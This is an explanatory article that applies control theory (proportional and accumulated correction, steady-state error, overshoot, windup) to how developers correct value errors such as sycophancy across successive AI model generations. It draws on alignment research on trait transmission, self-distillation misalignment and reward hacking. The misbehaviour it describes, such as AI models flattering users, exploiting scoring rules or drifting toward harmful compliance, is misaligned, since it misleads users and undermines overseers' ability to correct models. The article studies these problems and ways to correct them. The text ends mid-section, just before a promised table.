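# Gain, delay and steady-state error when AI systems correct the values of their successors

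## Correction between AI generations as a feedback loop

Each new model in a company's line of large language models inherits much from the one before it, including the dispositions that researchers loosely call its values, such as how readily it helps with a dangerous request, whether it flatters users, and whether it admits a mistake. Developers test each model for unwanted dispositions and try to correct them in the next. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with holding a quantity at a desired level, calls this a feedback loop, because a measurement of the last result determines the next adjustment. Such loops can go wrong when correction is too weak, too strong, or too late. AI systems now help to train their own successors, which raises the same question of how much of an inherited error each generation should remove.

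A generation here means one model in a series where each model learned partly from its predecessor's output, was trained partly by its predecessor, or is a repaired version of it.

### How values pass to a successor

The simplest route from one model to its successor is through a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers often fine-tune an existing checkpoint, which means training it further on new examples. The successor keeps whatever this training doesn't change.

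Training data is a less obvious route. Developers increasingly train better models on text written by existing ones. A model that flatters users will write flattering sample conversations, and a successor trained on them can pick up the habit. A trait may pass on even when the text shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a "teacher" model some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. It is uncertain how far this result generalises. Nature Asia's summary of the study notes that the mechanism is unclear and the traits were simple, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices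 and leaves the original weights unchanged.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, one of the methods surveyed in *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), an AI system supplies the feedback based on a set of written rules. If that system has a blind spot, it will give high scores to answers that share it. Earlier models also do much of the work around training. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic adds that no system yet designs and develops its successor without people.

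### The parts of the loop

Someone in a shower wants the water at 38 degrees. That temperature is the target, or set-point in control theory. The skin is the sensor, and the tap is the actuator, the part that acts on the water. If the water is four degrees too hot and the bather turns the tap far enough to cool it by two, the gain is one half, because the correction removes half of the measured error. The pipe between the tap and the shower head adds a delay, so the bather feels the effect of the tap's position some seconds ago.

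In AI development, the target is the set of values the developers want the model to have, perhaps written down as a description of how it should behave. The sensors are evaluations: test questions, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and, to a limited extent, inspection of the model's internal workings. Anything in training that shifts behaviour in a known direction can serve as an actuator, including RLHF and the choice of training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI showed low rates of misalignment (values that depart from the intended ones), regardless of the stage of training at which the text was added.

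Gain and delay also apply here, but time is measured in generations instead of seconds. If a developer uses test results from one model to correct its immediate successor, the delay is zero. If the successor is already in training when the results arrive, they can only affect the model after it, and the delay is one generation.

A smaller feedback loop runs inside the training of each model. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a loop in which the model is the system under control, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. The loop between generations contains this smaller one, so a whole run of RLHF, with all its internal adjustments, is part of a single correction from one generation to the next.

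### A model of inherited error

The simplest description of the outer loop is one line of arithmetic:

e(n+1) = e(n) + b − u(n)

Each generation's error equals the previous generation's error, plus the error that training adds, minus the correction. Control engineers call this an integrator, a system whose value stays the same unless an input changes it. No experiment has yet confirmed the assumption that successive AI models behave this way.

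| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | generation number | position of a model in its line |
| e | value error | signed distance between the model's values and the target along one dimension; zero is correct, and a negative value means that correction went past the target |
| b | renewed bias | error of constant size and direction that each round of training adds |
| u | correction | the amount that developers take off the error on the way to the next generation |
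| k | gain | fraction of the measured error that one generation's correction removes |
| d | delay | age, in generations, of the measurement behind a correction; zero means it comes from the immediate predecessor |
| h | strength of accumulated correction | weight that a correction gives to the sum of past errors |
| s | measurement bias | constant error in the instrument that measures e |

Developers see only a measurement of e, m(n) = e(n) + s + noise, where noise is random error that averages zero. Proportional correction is the rule u(n) = k × m(n − d), which removes a fixed fraction k of the latest available measurement. Accumulated correction, which engineers call integral action, adds a second term equal to h times the sum of all past measured errors. A loop is stable if disturbances in it die out. The steady-state error is the error that remains once the loop has settled. Overshoot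 means passing the target so that the error changes sign, as when developers correct a model that agrees with everything and end up with one that contradicts users who are right.

Whether a single correction is enough depends on b, the error that each round of training adds. For example, generation 0 might score 10 points too high on a test of flattery because of one bad batch of ratings, which the developers have since thrown away. If b = 0, every later generation will also score 10 points too high without correction, and a single correction of 10 points removes the error permanently. But if the raters themselves mildly prefer agreement, so that each round of training adds 2 points, the same correction leaves generation 1 at 2 points too high, generation 2 at 4 and generation 3 at 6. This bias needs correction for as long as the line continues.

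Developers who knew b exactly could subtract it from each generation without measuring the result, which engineers call open-loop control. But if they estimated b at 1.8 points when it was really 2, the remaining 0.2 would accumulate, and after fifty generations the error would be back at 10. This buildup of error is the main argument for measuring each generation.

There is evidence that training pushes values in a consistent direction. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 dimensions of behaviour while aligned models learned new tasks. The shifts followed a pattern, and safety, factuality and controllability were often among the most vulnerable dimensions. Training on example answers caused the largest and fastest changes, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers caused much smaller ones. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive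 Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that models increasingly complied with harmful requests over repeated rounds of training on their own outputs, in which the model from each round taught the next. Neither result establishes that the increment stays the same size from round to round, as a constant b requires.

The equation makes two further simplifications. It tracks one dimension at a time, although correcting for flattery may well disturb honesty or caution. It also assumes that the successor inherits the whole error. A more general version is e(n+1) = a × e(n) + b − u(n), where a is the inherited share, which the simple model sets to 1. Without correction, inherited errors would shrink somewhat with each generation if a were below 1 and grow if it were above 1.

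Real training probably does some of each. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted faults in 108 models, then applied seven methods that train a model to answer consistently, largely without outside labels. The methods generally suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) and amplified sycophancy (flattery), so a seems to depend on the fault. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's concern that misalignment that is rare today could compound from one generation to the next. Strictly, compounding requires a above 1. With a = 1 and a constant b, an uncorrected error still grows without limit, but it grows linearly, which leaves more time to notice it.

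### Where the idea comes from

The idea that errors might shrink along a line of AI systems goes back at least to Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI system that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right thing, correct their mistakes, and stay informed and in control. His argument starts from the premise that an ordinary agent will generally prefer to build successors that share its preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of the overseer's, the distortion persists, and if the copying also goes wrong, the preferences drift further. In the symbols above, the error in the first case has neither b nor u, and the second case adds a b or something less regular.

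A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It need not know these preferences exactly, because even an agent with a rough idea of them knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better. The agent therefore contributes its own correction toward the overseer's preferences. Christiano concludes that a range of similar starting preferences leads into the same "basin of attraction", and he compares successive corrigible systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

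He attaches conditions. The drift must stay too small to break corrigibility itself, and he grants that some small changes to a mind would still tip it off the beam. How close is close enough, and how fast the errors would shrink, he leaves open; by his own account the argument is not formal. (*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that testing and patching clear up the visible faults and then run out of fuel.)

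Beren Millidge made the link to control engineering explicit in his February 2025 post, *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*. The post concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems that go on to do the same. Christiano relies on the AI system to want the correction, whereas Millidge relies mostly on the developers, though he too hopes that a fairly well-aligned system would help, or at least not resist.

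It opens with a world where people want to reach Mars but have never thought of steering. Engineers there aim a rocket as precisely as they can and launch it. Turbulence and small variations in thrust shift its angle slightly, and over the distance to Mars the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Physicists in that world conclude that no one will ever hit a planet except by accident. Their reasoning is sound for an unsteered rocket, but real spacecraft carry instruments that detect deviations and thrusters that correct them, so nobody has to predict the deviations.

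Millidge thinks that many alignment theorists have reasoned like those physicists. They assumed that people must load exactly the right values into the first system, because nothing would correct mistakes later, and concluded that the task was hopeless. With feedback, the starting values need only be good enough for later correction to work, and he suggests that some existing models, including Claude, may already meet that standard. Feedback can also work without a good understanding of the system it controls, just as a thermostat works without a model of how heat moves through a house.

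Millidge then asks what a controller for AI values would need. Its sensors would be evaluations that cover most of the ways values can go wrong and run quickly compared with the pace of self-improvement. The actuators he lists are further training, direct editing of a model and steering of its internal activity. He requires only that applying more of an adjustment moves the model further in the intended direction, but together the actuators must reach every dimension along which values can vary. The controller also needs a target defined precisely enough to compute how far a model is from it. Finally, delay matters because a long one can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Millidge sees an advantage over physical machines here, because developers can pause between rounds of self-improvement until they have measured and corrected the latest model. Commenters on the post had the most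 doubts about the target and the sensors.

The spacecraft comparison counters the claim that the first system must be perfect, but it shows only that imprecise starting values don't guarantee failure. It doesn't provide a way to measure an AI system's values. Rocket engineers could already measure position and knew the physics of flight when they designed their controllers.

In a June 2025 position paper, Perrier calls for more mathematics than Millidge does, arguing that formal optimal control theory should be central to alignment. The paper sorts the places where control can act into ten layers, from hardware up to social institutions. One of its illustrations, w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), looks much like the equation above, but w stands for the weights of a single model and t counts the steps of one training run. The disturbance ξ is noise with a mean of zero, so nothing in the illustration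 represents a renewed bias.

### What researchers have estimated

There appear to be no published estimates of k, b or d for a real line of models. The nearest data come from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares eight releases from four model families in two phases. Between the phases, the overall success rate of attacks (attempts to draw out harmful answers) rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Within the GPT family, attacks that combined text with other media succeeded 18% more often while text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often, so a single safety score would have hidden these opposite changes.

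An outsider cannot work out b or k from figures like these, because they show only the change from one generation to the next, which equals b − u(n). A rise of 8 points could equally come from a bias of 8 with no correction or a bias of 20 with a correction of 12.

Other work measures or models related processes. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving systems, scores how far a model has moved from the initial one at each cycle. Its cycles revise prompts, and because it compares each model with the initial one, a descendant with no drift is still 10 points off target if the initial model was. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a gain and a delay in its equations, but its loop models research capability. The gain is how strongly a rise in capability boosts further research, so it amplifies changes in capability, whereas the k of a value correction reduces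 error.

To separate b from u, a developer could train two successors from the same predecessor, one with the correction and one without. The uncorrected model's change in error would give b. The difference in error between the two models would give u, and dividing u by the measured error would give k. To find d, the developer would need records of which model's test results led to each change in training. For a commercial model, the comparison requires paying for a second training run, which may partly explain why nobody has published the numbers.

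## Theory: proportional correction leaves a steady-state error

Even without published values for k and b, the model of inherited error shows what happens when developers remove the same fraction of the error at every generation. Suppose for now that they measure the error exactly and use the result to correct the immediate successor, so that measurement bias, noise and delay are all zero. The correction is then u(n) = k × e(n), and putting it into e(n+1) = e(n) + b − u(n) gives

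e(n+1) = (1 − k) × e(n) + b

Each generation keeps a share 1 − k of its predecessor's error and adds b. Freeman and Chen (2023) derive an equation of the same form for a controller that regulates the temperature in a 3D printer, in *General solutions to first-order DT system, stability and convergence*, lecture notes for a control course at MIT. The algebra below is standard, but applying it to AI models relies on the inheritance equation, which is untested.

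If b is zero, the error after n generations is (1 − k)^n times the starting error, so developers can remove a one-off error gradually. For example, if a model scores 10 points too high on a test of flattery and the gain is one half, its first three successors score 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points too high, and the seventh is within a tenth of a point of the target.

A renewed bias changes the outcome. Once the loop has settled, e(n+1) and e(n) are the same number, and solving for it gives

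steady-state error = b / k

The full solution is e(n) = b/k + (1 − k)^n × (e(0) − b/k). If the loop is stable, the second term, which contains the starting error, shrinks towards zero and leaves a constant error of b/k. If the raters' mild preference for agreement adds 2 points per generation and developers remove half the error each time, the scores run 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on, settling at 4.

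### Why some error has to remain

The error stops changing when the correction removes exactly what training adds, which is 2 points per generation in this example. Since the correction removes half of the error, this happens only when the error is 4 points. If a generation did reach zero error, its developers would find nothing to correct, and the raters' preference would put the next model 2 points off again.

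VisSim's tutorial page *Proportional action analysed* explains this with a tank of water. A controller holds the level steady by adjusting the outflow, and then the inflow rises and stays higher. The level stops changing only when the outflow matches the inflow again. But the controller keeps the outlet wider open only while the level is above its set-point, so the level settles above it. The extra inflow corresponds to b and the excess level to the value error.

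*Proportional-only Offset*, a page of an online control textbook, gives the example of a cruise control that holds 70 miles per hour on level ground with the throttle at 40%, and opens the throttle by two percentage points for every mile per hour lost. On a hill that needs a throttle of 50%, the car slows to 65 miles per hour, the speed at which the controller opens the throttle that far, and stays there until the road levels out. Engineers call the shortfall offset or droop, and researchers have found the same effect when they use proportional controllers inside language models.

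The controller in Freeman and Chen's printer leaves no steady-state error, because nothing in their example disturbs the temperature. A later set of slides for the same lecture, MIT's *First Order Systems* (2025), adds "Not true in general!" VisSim explains that when a process accumulates its input, as the inheritance equation does, proportional control reaches a new set-point exactly, but a lasting disturbance leaves an offset. So if a developer revised the description of how its models should behave, and training added no bias, later models would reach the new target with no remaining error.

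Developers who saw the flattery score stay at 4 for several generations might conclude that their correction had stopped working and drop it. The score would then climb to 6, 8 and 10. They could also infer only the ratio of b to k from the flat score, because a bias of 1 with a gain of one quarter would lead to the same score.

### How the gain shapes the path

The table follows the same line of models, with a starting error of 10 and b = 2, under five different gains.

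| Gain k | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.38 | 4.19 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 2.2 | 10 | −10 | 14 | −14.8 | 19.8 | −21.7 | never |

All of these patterns follow from the factor 1 − k, which multiplies the error's distance from its resting value b/k at every generation. For gains between 0 and 1, the factor is a positive fraction, so the error approaches b/k smoothly from one side. At a gain of 1, the factor is zero, so the error reaches b/k in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the error alternates between the two sides of b/k and gets closer each time. At 2, the factor is −1 and the swings stay the same size (here the error would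 alternate between 10 and −8), and above 2 they grow. The loop is therefore stable for gains above 0 and below 2. Freeman and Chen derive the same limits for the printer, and the MIT slides plot the smooth, alternating and growing cases.

With a gain of 1.5, generation 1 overshoots the target and reaches −3. Generation 3, at 0.25, is still slightly too agreeable, though it is below the resting value of 1.33. Later generations alternate around the resting value without crossing the target again.

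Weak correction can also fail to reduce the error. With a gain of 0.2, correction removes 2 points from an error of 10, training adds 2 back, and the error stays at 10. With a gain of 0.1, the error would climb from 10 towards 20, even though every generation was corrected in the right direction.

A gain of 1 removes the whole inherited error in each generation but still leaves an error of b. The developers measure a model that is 2 points off and correct by 2 points, but training the successor adds 2 more, which no measurement of the predecessor could have included. Larger gains reduce the error further by correcting for more than the measured error. But k must stay below 2 for the correction to be stable, so b/k is always more than b/2, and no stable proportional correction can bring the settled error down to half the bias. Gains near 2 are also slow to settle. At a gain of 1.9, each swing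 is nine tenths the size of the last, so the swings take 22 generations to shrink to a tenth of their original size.

MIT's *Digital Control Example* (2004) shows the same tradeoff between a small steady-state error and a response without oscillation in a different system. The lowest of three gains gives a slow approach, the middle one gives a response in a single step, and the highest gives an oscillation. The steady-state error is large in all three cases and falls as the gain rises.

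### Allowing for the bias

The result for a gain of 1 depends on when developers measure. Suppose they also test the successor after its main training, when it already has the new bias, and correct that same model before finishing it. The rule becomes e(n+1) = (1 − k) × (e(n) + b), which settles at b/k − b. With b = 2, a gain of one half then leaves an error of 2 points instead of 4, and a gain of 1 leaves none. But the last correction is itself a round of training, so any bias it adds enters after the last measurement and remains. Testing after the main training therefore helps more when the bias comes from that training than when it comes from the correction.

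Developers can also keep the proportional correction and subtract an estimate of the bias at every generation. The error then settles at the part of b that the estimate missed, divided by k. If developers estimate a bias of 2 as 1.8, as in the earlier example, a gain of one half would hold the error at 0.4 instead of letting it build up.

*Proportional-only Offset* describes the industrial version, in which an operator switches the controller to manual, adjusts the valve until the reading is right, and switches it back. But someone has to repeat this whenever conditions change. Accumulated correction makes the adjustment automatically and can remove the steady-state error.

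### When a successor inherits only part of the error

If a successor inherits a share a of the error instead of all of it, the equation becomes e(n+1) = (a − k) × e(n) + b, and the error settles at

b / (1 − a + k)

Setting a to 1 gives b/k again. For stability, k must now lie between a − 1 and a + 1.

The inherited share matters much more when correction is weak than when it is strong. With b = 2, lowering the share from 1 to 0.9 reduces the settled error from 4 to 3.3 at a gain of 0.5, and from 40 to 13.3 at a gain of 0.05. With a share of 0.9 and no correction, the error settles at 20 instead of growing forever, so bounded errors in a line of models are not by themselves evidence that correction works.

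Shares above 1 are more dangerous. If a is 1.1, inherited errors grow by a tenth each generation without correction, and a gain of 0.05 is too small to stop this growth. The gain must exceed 0.1 for the error to settle, whereas with full inheritance any positive gain below 2 is enough. If a differs between faults, as Africa and Mani's results suggest, a weak correction tuned on a fault that fades by itself could fail on one that grows.

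A model with an inherited share below 1 also won't necessarily drift towards the target. MIT's *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Steady State* (2024) extends the printer example by letting heat escape, so that only part of the previous temperature carries over to the next step. The escaping heat pulls the printer towards the temperature of its surroundings rather than the desired temperature. In the equation for the error, the heat loss lowers a and introduces a b. Fresh training data could affect a successor in the same way, diluting what it inherited and pulling it towards whatever values the data contains.

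### A bias that grows

This assumes that the bias b stays constant, but it might grow, for instance if each generation did more of the work of training the next. Suppose the bias starts at 2 and increases by half a point per generation, while developers keep the gain at one half. The errors run 10, 7, 6, 6, 6.5, 7.25, 8.1, and then rise by close to 1 point per generation without limit. In general, if the bias grows by c per generation, the error eventually grows by c/k per generation, so a higher gain slows the rise but doesn't stop it. The early figures could mislead developers, because the first two corrections reduce the error from 10 to 6.

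Developers could hold the error at 4 by raising the gain in proportion to the bias, from 0.5 when the bias is 2 to 1 when it is 4. After twelve generations the bias would be 8 and the gain would be 2, the limit of stability.

A target that moves by the same amount each generation is a milder problem. Models fall behind by that amount each time, which has the same effect as a constant b and leaves a constant error. The textbook chapter *Design Using Transform Techniques* calls systems "Type I" if they follow a steadily moving target with a fixed, finite error.

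Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, found such a lag in a model of personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and closes a fraction λ of the gap between the two at every update, while the user's values follow a society that drifts at a constant speed v. The estimate ends up trailing the user's values by v/λ, which is equivalent to b/k. An assistant that closes a tenth of the gap each time ends up ten updates' worth of change behind. The model describes updates to one assistant's estimate of one person's values, so the result supports the mathematics but isn't evidence about successive AI models. The assistant can also influence its user in the model. Stronger influence doesn't change the gap between them, but makes both lag further behind society.

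### Human verification as the gain

An economic model of advanced AI arrives at a similar formula. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something that people have to maintain. They represent it by a number τ between 0 (none) and 1 (perfect), which changes at the rate

(1 − τ) × T − τ × η × Δm

T is the share of human time that goes into steering AI systems and verifying their work. Δm is the "measurability gap", roughly the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply minus the share whose results people can afford to check. The sensitivity η sets how fast alignment decays for a given gap. The product η × Δm is the drift, which the model sets to zero if people can check more tasks than agents can do. With T and the drift constant, alignment settles at

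T / (T + drift)

and the misalignment that remains, 1 − τ, is drift / (T + drift). This is the partial-inheritance formula, with T in the place of k and the drift in the place of b. The drift also takes the place of 1 − a, because it acts only on the alignment that is left, so it weakens as misalignment grows. When T is much larger than the drift, the remaining misalignment is close to drift / T, the counterpart of b/k.

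For example, if η = 1 and the gap is 0.4, the drift is 0.4. If people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, alignment settles at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If they spend half, it settles at 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If they spend all of it, alignment reaches only 0.71. This is the highest value the model allows here, because T is a share of a fixed budget that also has to cover other work and practice. With no oversight, alignment decays exponentially towards zero, losing about a third of its value in each unit of time.

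Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen as computing power grows, so this is a case of growing bias. In their illustrative scenarios, keeping T at a tenth of human time is eventually not enough, and alignment declines. Raising T partway through keeps alignment higher. They also consider firms that use AI to check AI. Checkers that share the blind spots of the systems they check would miss the same errors. The model represents this by multiplying η, so the drift rises even though more of the work appears to be checked.

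Several assumptions limit how well the formula applies to AI generations. It treats alignment as a single quantity that changes continuously and without delay, rather than in steps from one model to the next. Continuous correction of this kind can't overshoot, so the formula can't reproduce the alternating errors that appear when k exceeds 1. It also assumes that an hour of verification repairs more when there is more misalignment to find, which makes the correction proportional.

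That last assumption produces the steady state. In an earlier equation in the same paper, human effort raises alignment and drift lowers it, both at rates that don't depend on the current level of alignment. With constant inputs, alignment would then rise or fall steadily until it hit a limit, unless the two rates happened to cancel. Choosing between the two equations would require data on whether the same oversight effort fixes more problems in a badly misaligned system than in a nearly aligned one.

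## Theory: accumulated correction removes the error and can overshoot

To remove the error of b/k that proportional correction leaves, accumulated correction adds a term based on the running sum of errors:

u(n) = k × e(n) + h × z(n), where z(n) = e(0) + e(1) + … + e(n)

Measurement is again exact, with no delay. Suppose that the loop settles, so that neither the error nor the correction changes any more. The sum grows or shrinks by e at every generation, so it can stay constant only if e is zero. At zero error the proportional term is zero too, and the sum has to supply the whole correction that offsets the bias. That requires h × z = b, or

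z = b / h

The earlier line of models had a starting flattery error of 10, a bias of 2 and a gain of one half. With accumulated correction added at h = 0.2, the errors run 10, 5, 1.5, −0.55, −1.47, −1.63, −1.39 and then return to zero. Proportional correction alone would have left them at 4. The sum of past errors settles at 10 and contributes 2 points of correction per generation, exactly offsetting what the raters' preference adds, without anyone having to estimate that preference. If the preference later strengthened to 3 points, the sum would climb to 15 and the error would return to zero again. However, generations 3 to 10 overshoot the target and are too disagreeable.

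*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) proves the zero-error result for continuous control. The process need not be linear or stay the same over time, as long as the loop settles. For AI models, this means the settled error would be zero even if successors inherited only part of their predecessor's error. *PID Control*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives "automatic reset" as an older name for accumulated correction, since the sum replaces the operator's manual adjustment.

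### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved a more general result. To hold the error at zero even when the system's properties shift slightly, a controller needs feedback from the quantity it controls and an internal part that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. When the error is zero, the feedback signal is also zero, so the correction that cancels the disturbance has to come from inside the controller. A constant bias has the simplest pattern, and an accumulated sum can reproduce it because the sum stays the same when nothing is added.

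According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), feedback from the error alone reduces the final error only with high gain, whereas adding an internal model brings it to exactly zero with moderate gain. The controller is then more complex, since it must include the internal model and anything needed to keep the loop stable.

Developers who subtract a fixed estimate of the bias also have a model of it, in a sense, but no feedback adjusts the estimate when it is wrong. A plain sum of past errors would not cancel a bias that alternated between, say, major and minor releases, because the sum stops changing when the error is zero and so can only cancel a constant bias.

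### Why the error overshoots

The resting value of the sum also fixes the total of the errors along the way. If the sum starts from nothing and ends at b/h, then

e(0) + e(1) + e(2) + … = b / h

Åström and Murray derive the continuous version, in which the final correction equals the strength of the accumulated term times the total error. In the example, the total error must be 2/0.2 = 10. Generation 0 accounts for all of it, so the later errors must add up to zero. Generations 1 and 2 are together 6.5 points too high, so the errors of the generations after them must add up to −6.5.

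A stable line overshoots whenever its starting error is larger than b/h. Without renewed bias, its errors must add up to zero, so negative errors must follow any positive inherited one, whatever the values of k and h. Accumulated correction therefore does worst on one-off errors, which need it least because proportional correction with a gain of up to 1 removes them without overshoot.

If a process and its linear controller both accumulate their inputs, the response to a changed target must overshoot. Lau and Middleton's *Switched Integrator Control Schemes for Integrating Plants* describes this as a fundamental limitation of linear control. Zhu's *On overshoot and integrators* (2014) extends the result to loops with more accumulating stages than the target signal requires. These theorems concern continuous systems, but adding up errors generation by generation leads to the same conclusion,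 provided that successors inherit errors in full.

Revising the target can cause overshoot. Suppose the line has settled, with a sum of 10 that offsets the bias, and the developers then decide that their models should be 10 points less agreeable. The bias hasn't changed, so the sum must end where it began, and the new errors must total zero. They run 10, 3, −1.1, −2.93, −3.26 and −2.77 before returning to zero. If the developers had kept the sum fixed at 10 and used only the proportional term to correct the errors, they would have run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, with no overshoot.

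### Ways to avoid it

The same figures apply to a developer who knows the bias exactly and starts the sum at b/h = 10 when generation 0 is 10 points off. The correct estimate doubles the overshoot, from −1.63 to −3.26, because the sum starts at the right value and the inherited error then pushes it too high. A good starting estimate helps if there is little inherited error. With no inherited error, an exact estimate keeps every generation on target, and with an estimate of 1.8 the errors total 1 point instead of 10.

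If the inherited error is large, developers should leave it out of the sum. For example, they could hold the sum at its starting value of 10 and start adding errors to it only when the error falls below 1 point. The errors would run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.19, and the overshoot would be only 0.2.

Without an estimate, developers could instead keep the sum at zero while the error is large, which is one of the schemes Lau and Middleton analyse. They reason that a controller needs accumulated correction to cancel a lasting disturbance, but not to reach a new target. While the sum is off, the error approaches b/k, so if the threshold for switching the sum on is below b/k, the error might never reach it. In the example, b/k is 4. With a threshold of 5, the errors are 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75, 3.43, 2.08, 0.99 and 0.25, and then overshoot to −0.37. This scheme reduces the overshoot but delays getting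 near the target by several generations.

Lau and Middleton also consider capping the sum. If it can contribute at most 2 points, the errors in the example halve each time and never cross zero, but only because the cap happens to equal the bias. With a cap of 3 points, the overshoot is −1.27, hardly better than with no cap, and with a cap of 1.8 points, a permanent error of 0.4 returns. In a simulation of their three schemes (the third holds the sum constant instead of resetting it), resetting did best, with an overshoot of about 1%.

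The theorem doesn't apply to these schemes because a rule that switches on and off isn't linear. Beker, Hollot and Chait (2001), in *Plant with integrator*, had already given an example of a resetting controller that avoids overshoot where every linear controller must overshoot. Zhao, Nešić and colleagues, in *Overcoming overshoot performance limitations of linear systems with reset control*, developed a more general design for cases where any overshoot is unacceptable, such as controlling an aircraft's pitch during landing. Their design requires the initial error to be known and the controller to track how fast the error is changing.

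Zhu's theorem also assumes that the controller uses only the difference between the target and the result. *PID Control* describes a way around this called set-point weighting, in which the proportional term responds only partly, or not at all, to the new target. In the example of the revised target, developers could compute the proportional term from the old target and the sum from the new one. The errors would then be 10, 8, 5.4, 3.02, 1.23, 0.08, −0.5, −0.7, with about a fifth of the original overshoot. The sum must always use the true target, or the result will settle in the wrong place.

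### How strong the accumulated correction can be

To find the stability limits, write the inheritance equation for two successive generations and subtract one from the other. The bias cancels, which leaves

e(n+2) = (2 − k − h) × e(n+1) − (1 − k) × e(n)

Solutions of this equation are built from powers r^n, where r is a root of

r² − (2 − k − h) × r + (1 − k) = 0

The errors die out if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The standard test for a quadratic has two parts. The product of the roots, 1 − k, must lie between −1 and 1, and the expression on the left must be positive at r = 1 and at r = −1. Working these out gives

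0 < k < 2 and 0 < h < 4 − 2k

A higher gain therefore lowers the limit on accumulated correction. The table uses the same starting error, bias and gain as before and varies h, which must stay below 3.

| Strength h | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 6 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.38 | 4.19 | 4.09 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.43 | 3.17 | 2.38 | 1.87 | 1.52 | 0 |
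| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | −0.55 | −1.47 | −1.63 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | −6.5 | −1.75 | 2.38 | 2.06 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 10 | −25 | 37.5 | −51.3 | 68.4 | −90.6 | 119.9 | never |

Accumulated correction can't remove the error without a proportional term. When that term is absent (k = 0), the product of the roots is 1, so the swings never shrink. Åström and Murray note that accumulated correction alone can control any stable process if the demands on it are modest, but a line of models that inherits errors in full isn't stable by itself. If successors inherited only part of the error, a weak accumulated correction would be enough on its own.

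For gains up to 1, the error doesn't oscillate as long as the quadratic has real, non-negative roots. This requires 2 − k − h to be at least 2√(1 − k), which rearranges to

h ≤ (1 − √(1 − k))²

With a gain of one half, the limit is about 0.086. The example's value of 0.2 is well above it, so the error oscillates around zero, and its amplitude is multiplied by √(1 − k), or about 0.71, each generation. Below the limit, the error crosses zero at most once, although it can overshoot by a large amount. At k = 1 and h = 1, exactly on the limit, the errors run 10, −8, 0, 0. The second generation reaches the target, but the first is almost as far off as the starting model.

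A small h avoids overshoot but takes longer to remove the error. With h = 0.05 the error never crosses zero, but the errors must total 40, and the tenth generation is still 0.8 points too agreeable. In the example, h = 0.08 is a reasonable compromise. The errors are 10, 6.2, 3.8, 2.3, 1.37, 0.79 and 0.44, and the later overshoot is less than 0.05 points.

### Windup

Training can deliver only so much correction. Developers might refuse to train a model against flattery so hard that it became less useful, or there might be only so much suitable training text. If the rule requires more correction than training can deliver, the error lasts longer and the sum of past errors keeps growing in the meantime, which engineers call windup.

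Suppose that one round of training can shift the example's models by at most 4 points. Because the bias adds 2 points each generation, the error can fall by only 2 points per generation. It reaches zero at generation 5, but by then the sum is 30, three times the amount needed to offset the bias, and the rule gives a correction of 6 points. Training can supply only 4, which makes the next model 2 points too disagreeable. The error keeps falling to −4.8, about three times the overshoot without a limit.

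Åström and Murray simulate the same effect in a cruise control on a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. Twenty seconds after the hill begins, the car is back at its set speed, but the throttle stays fully open because the sum of past errors is still large. The car overshoots the set speed and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

*PID Control* gives several remedies. One is to leave an error out of the sum whenever adding it would push the correction further beyond its limit. Another, back-calculation, lowers the sum until the correction computed by the rule equals what the actuator can deliver. The table shows both applied to the line of models, with back-calculation adjusting the sum fully at each generation.

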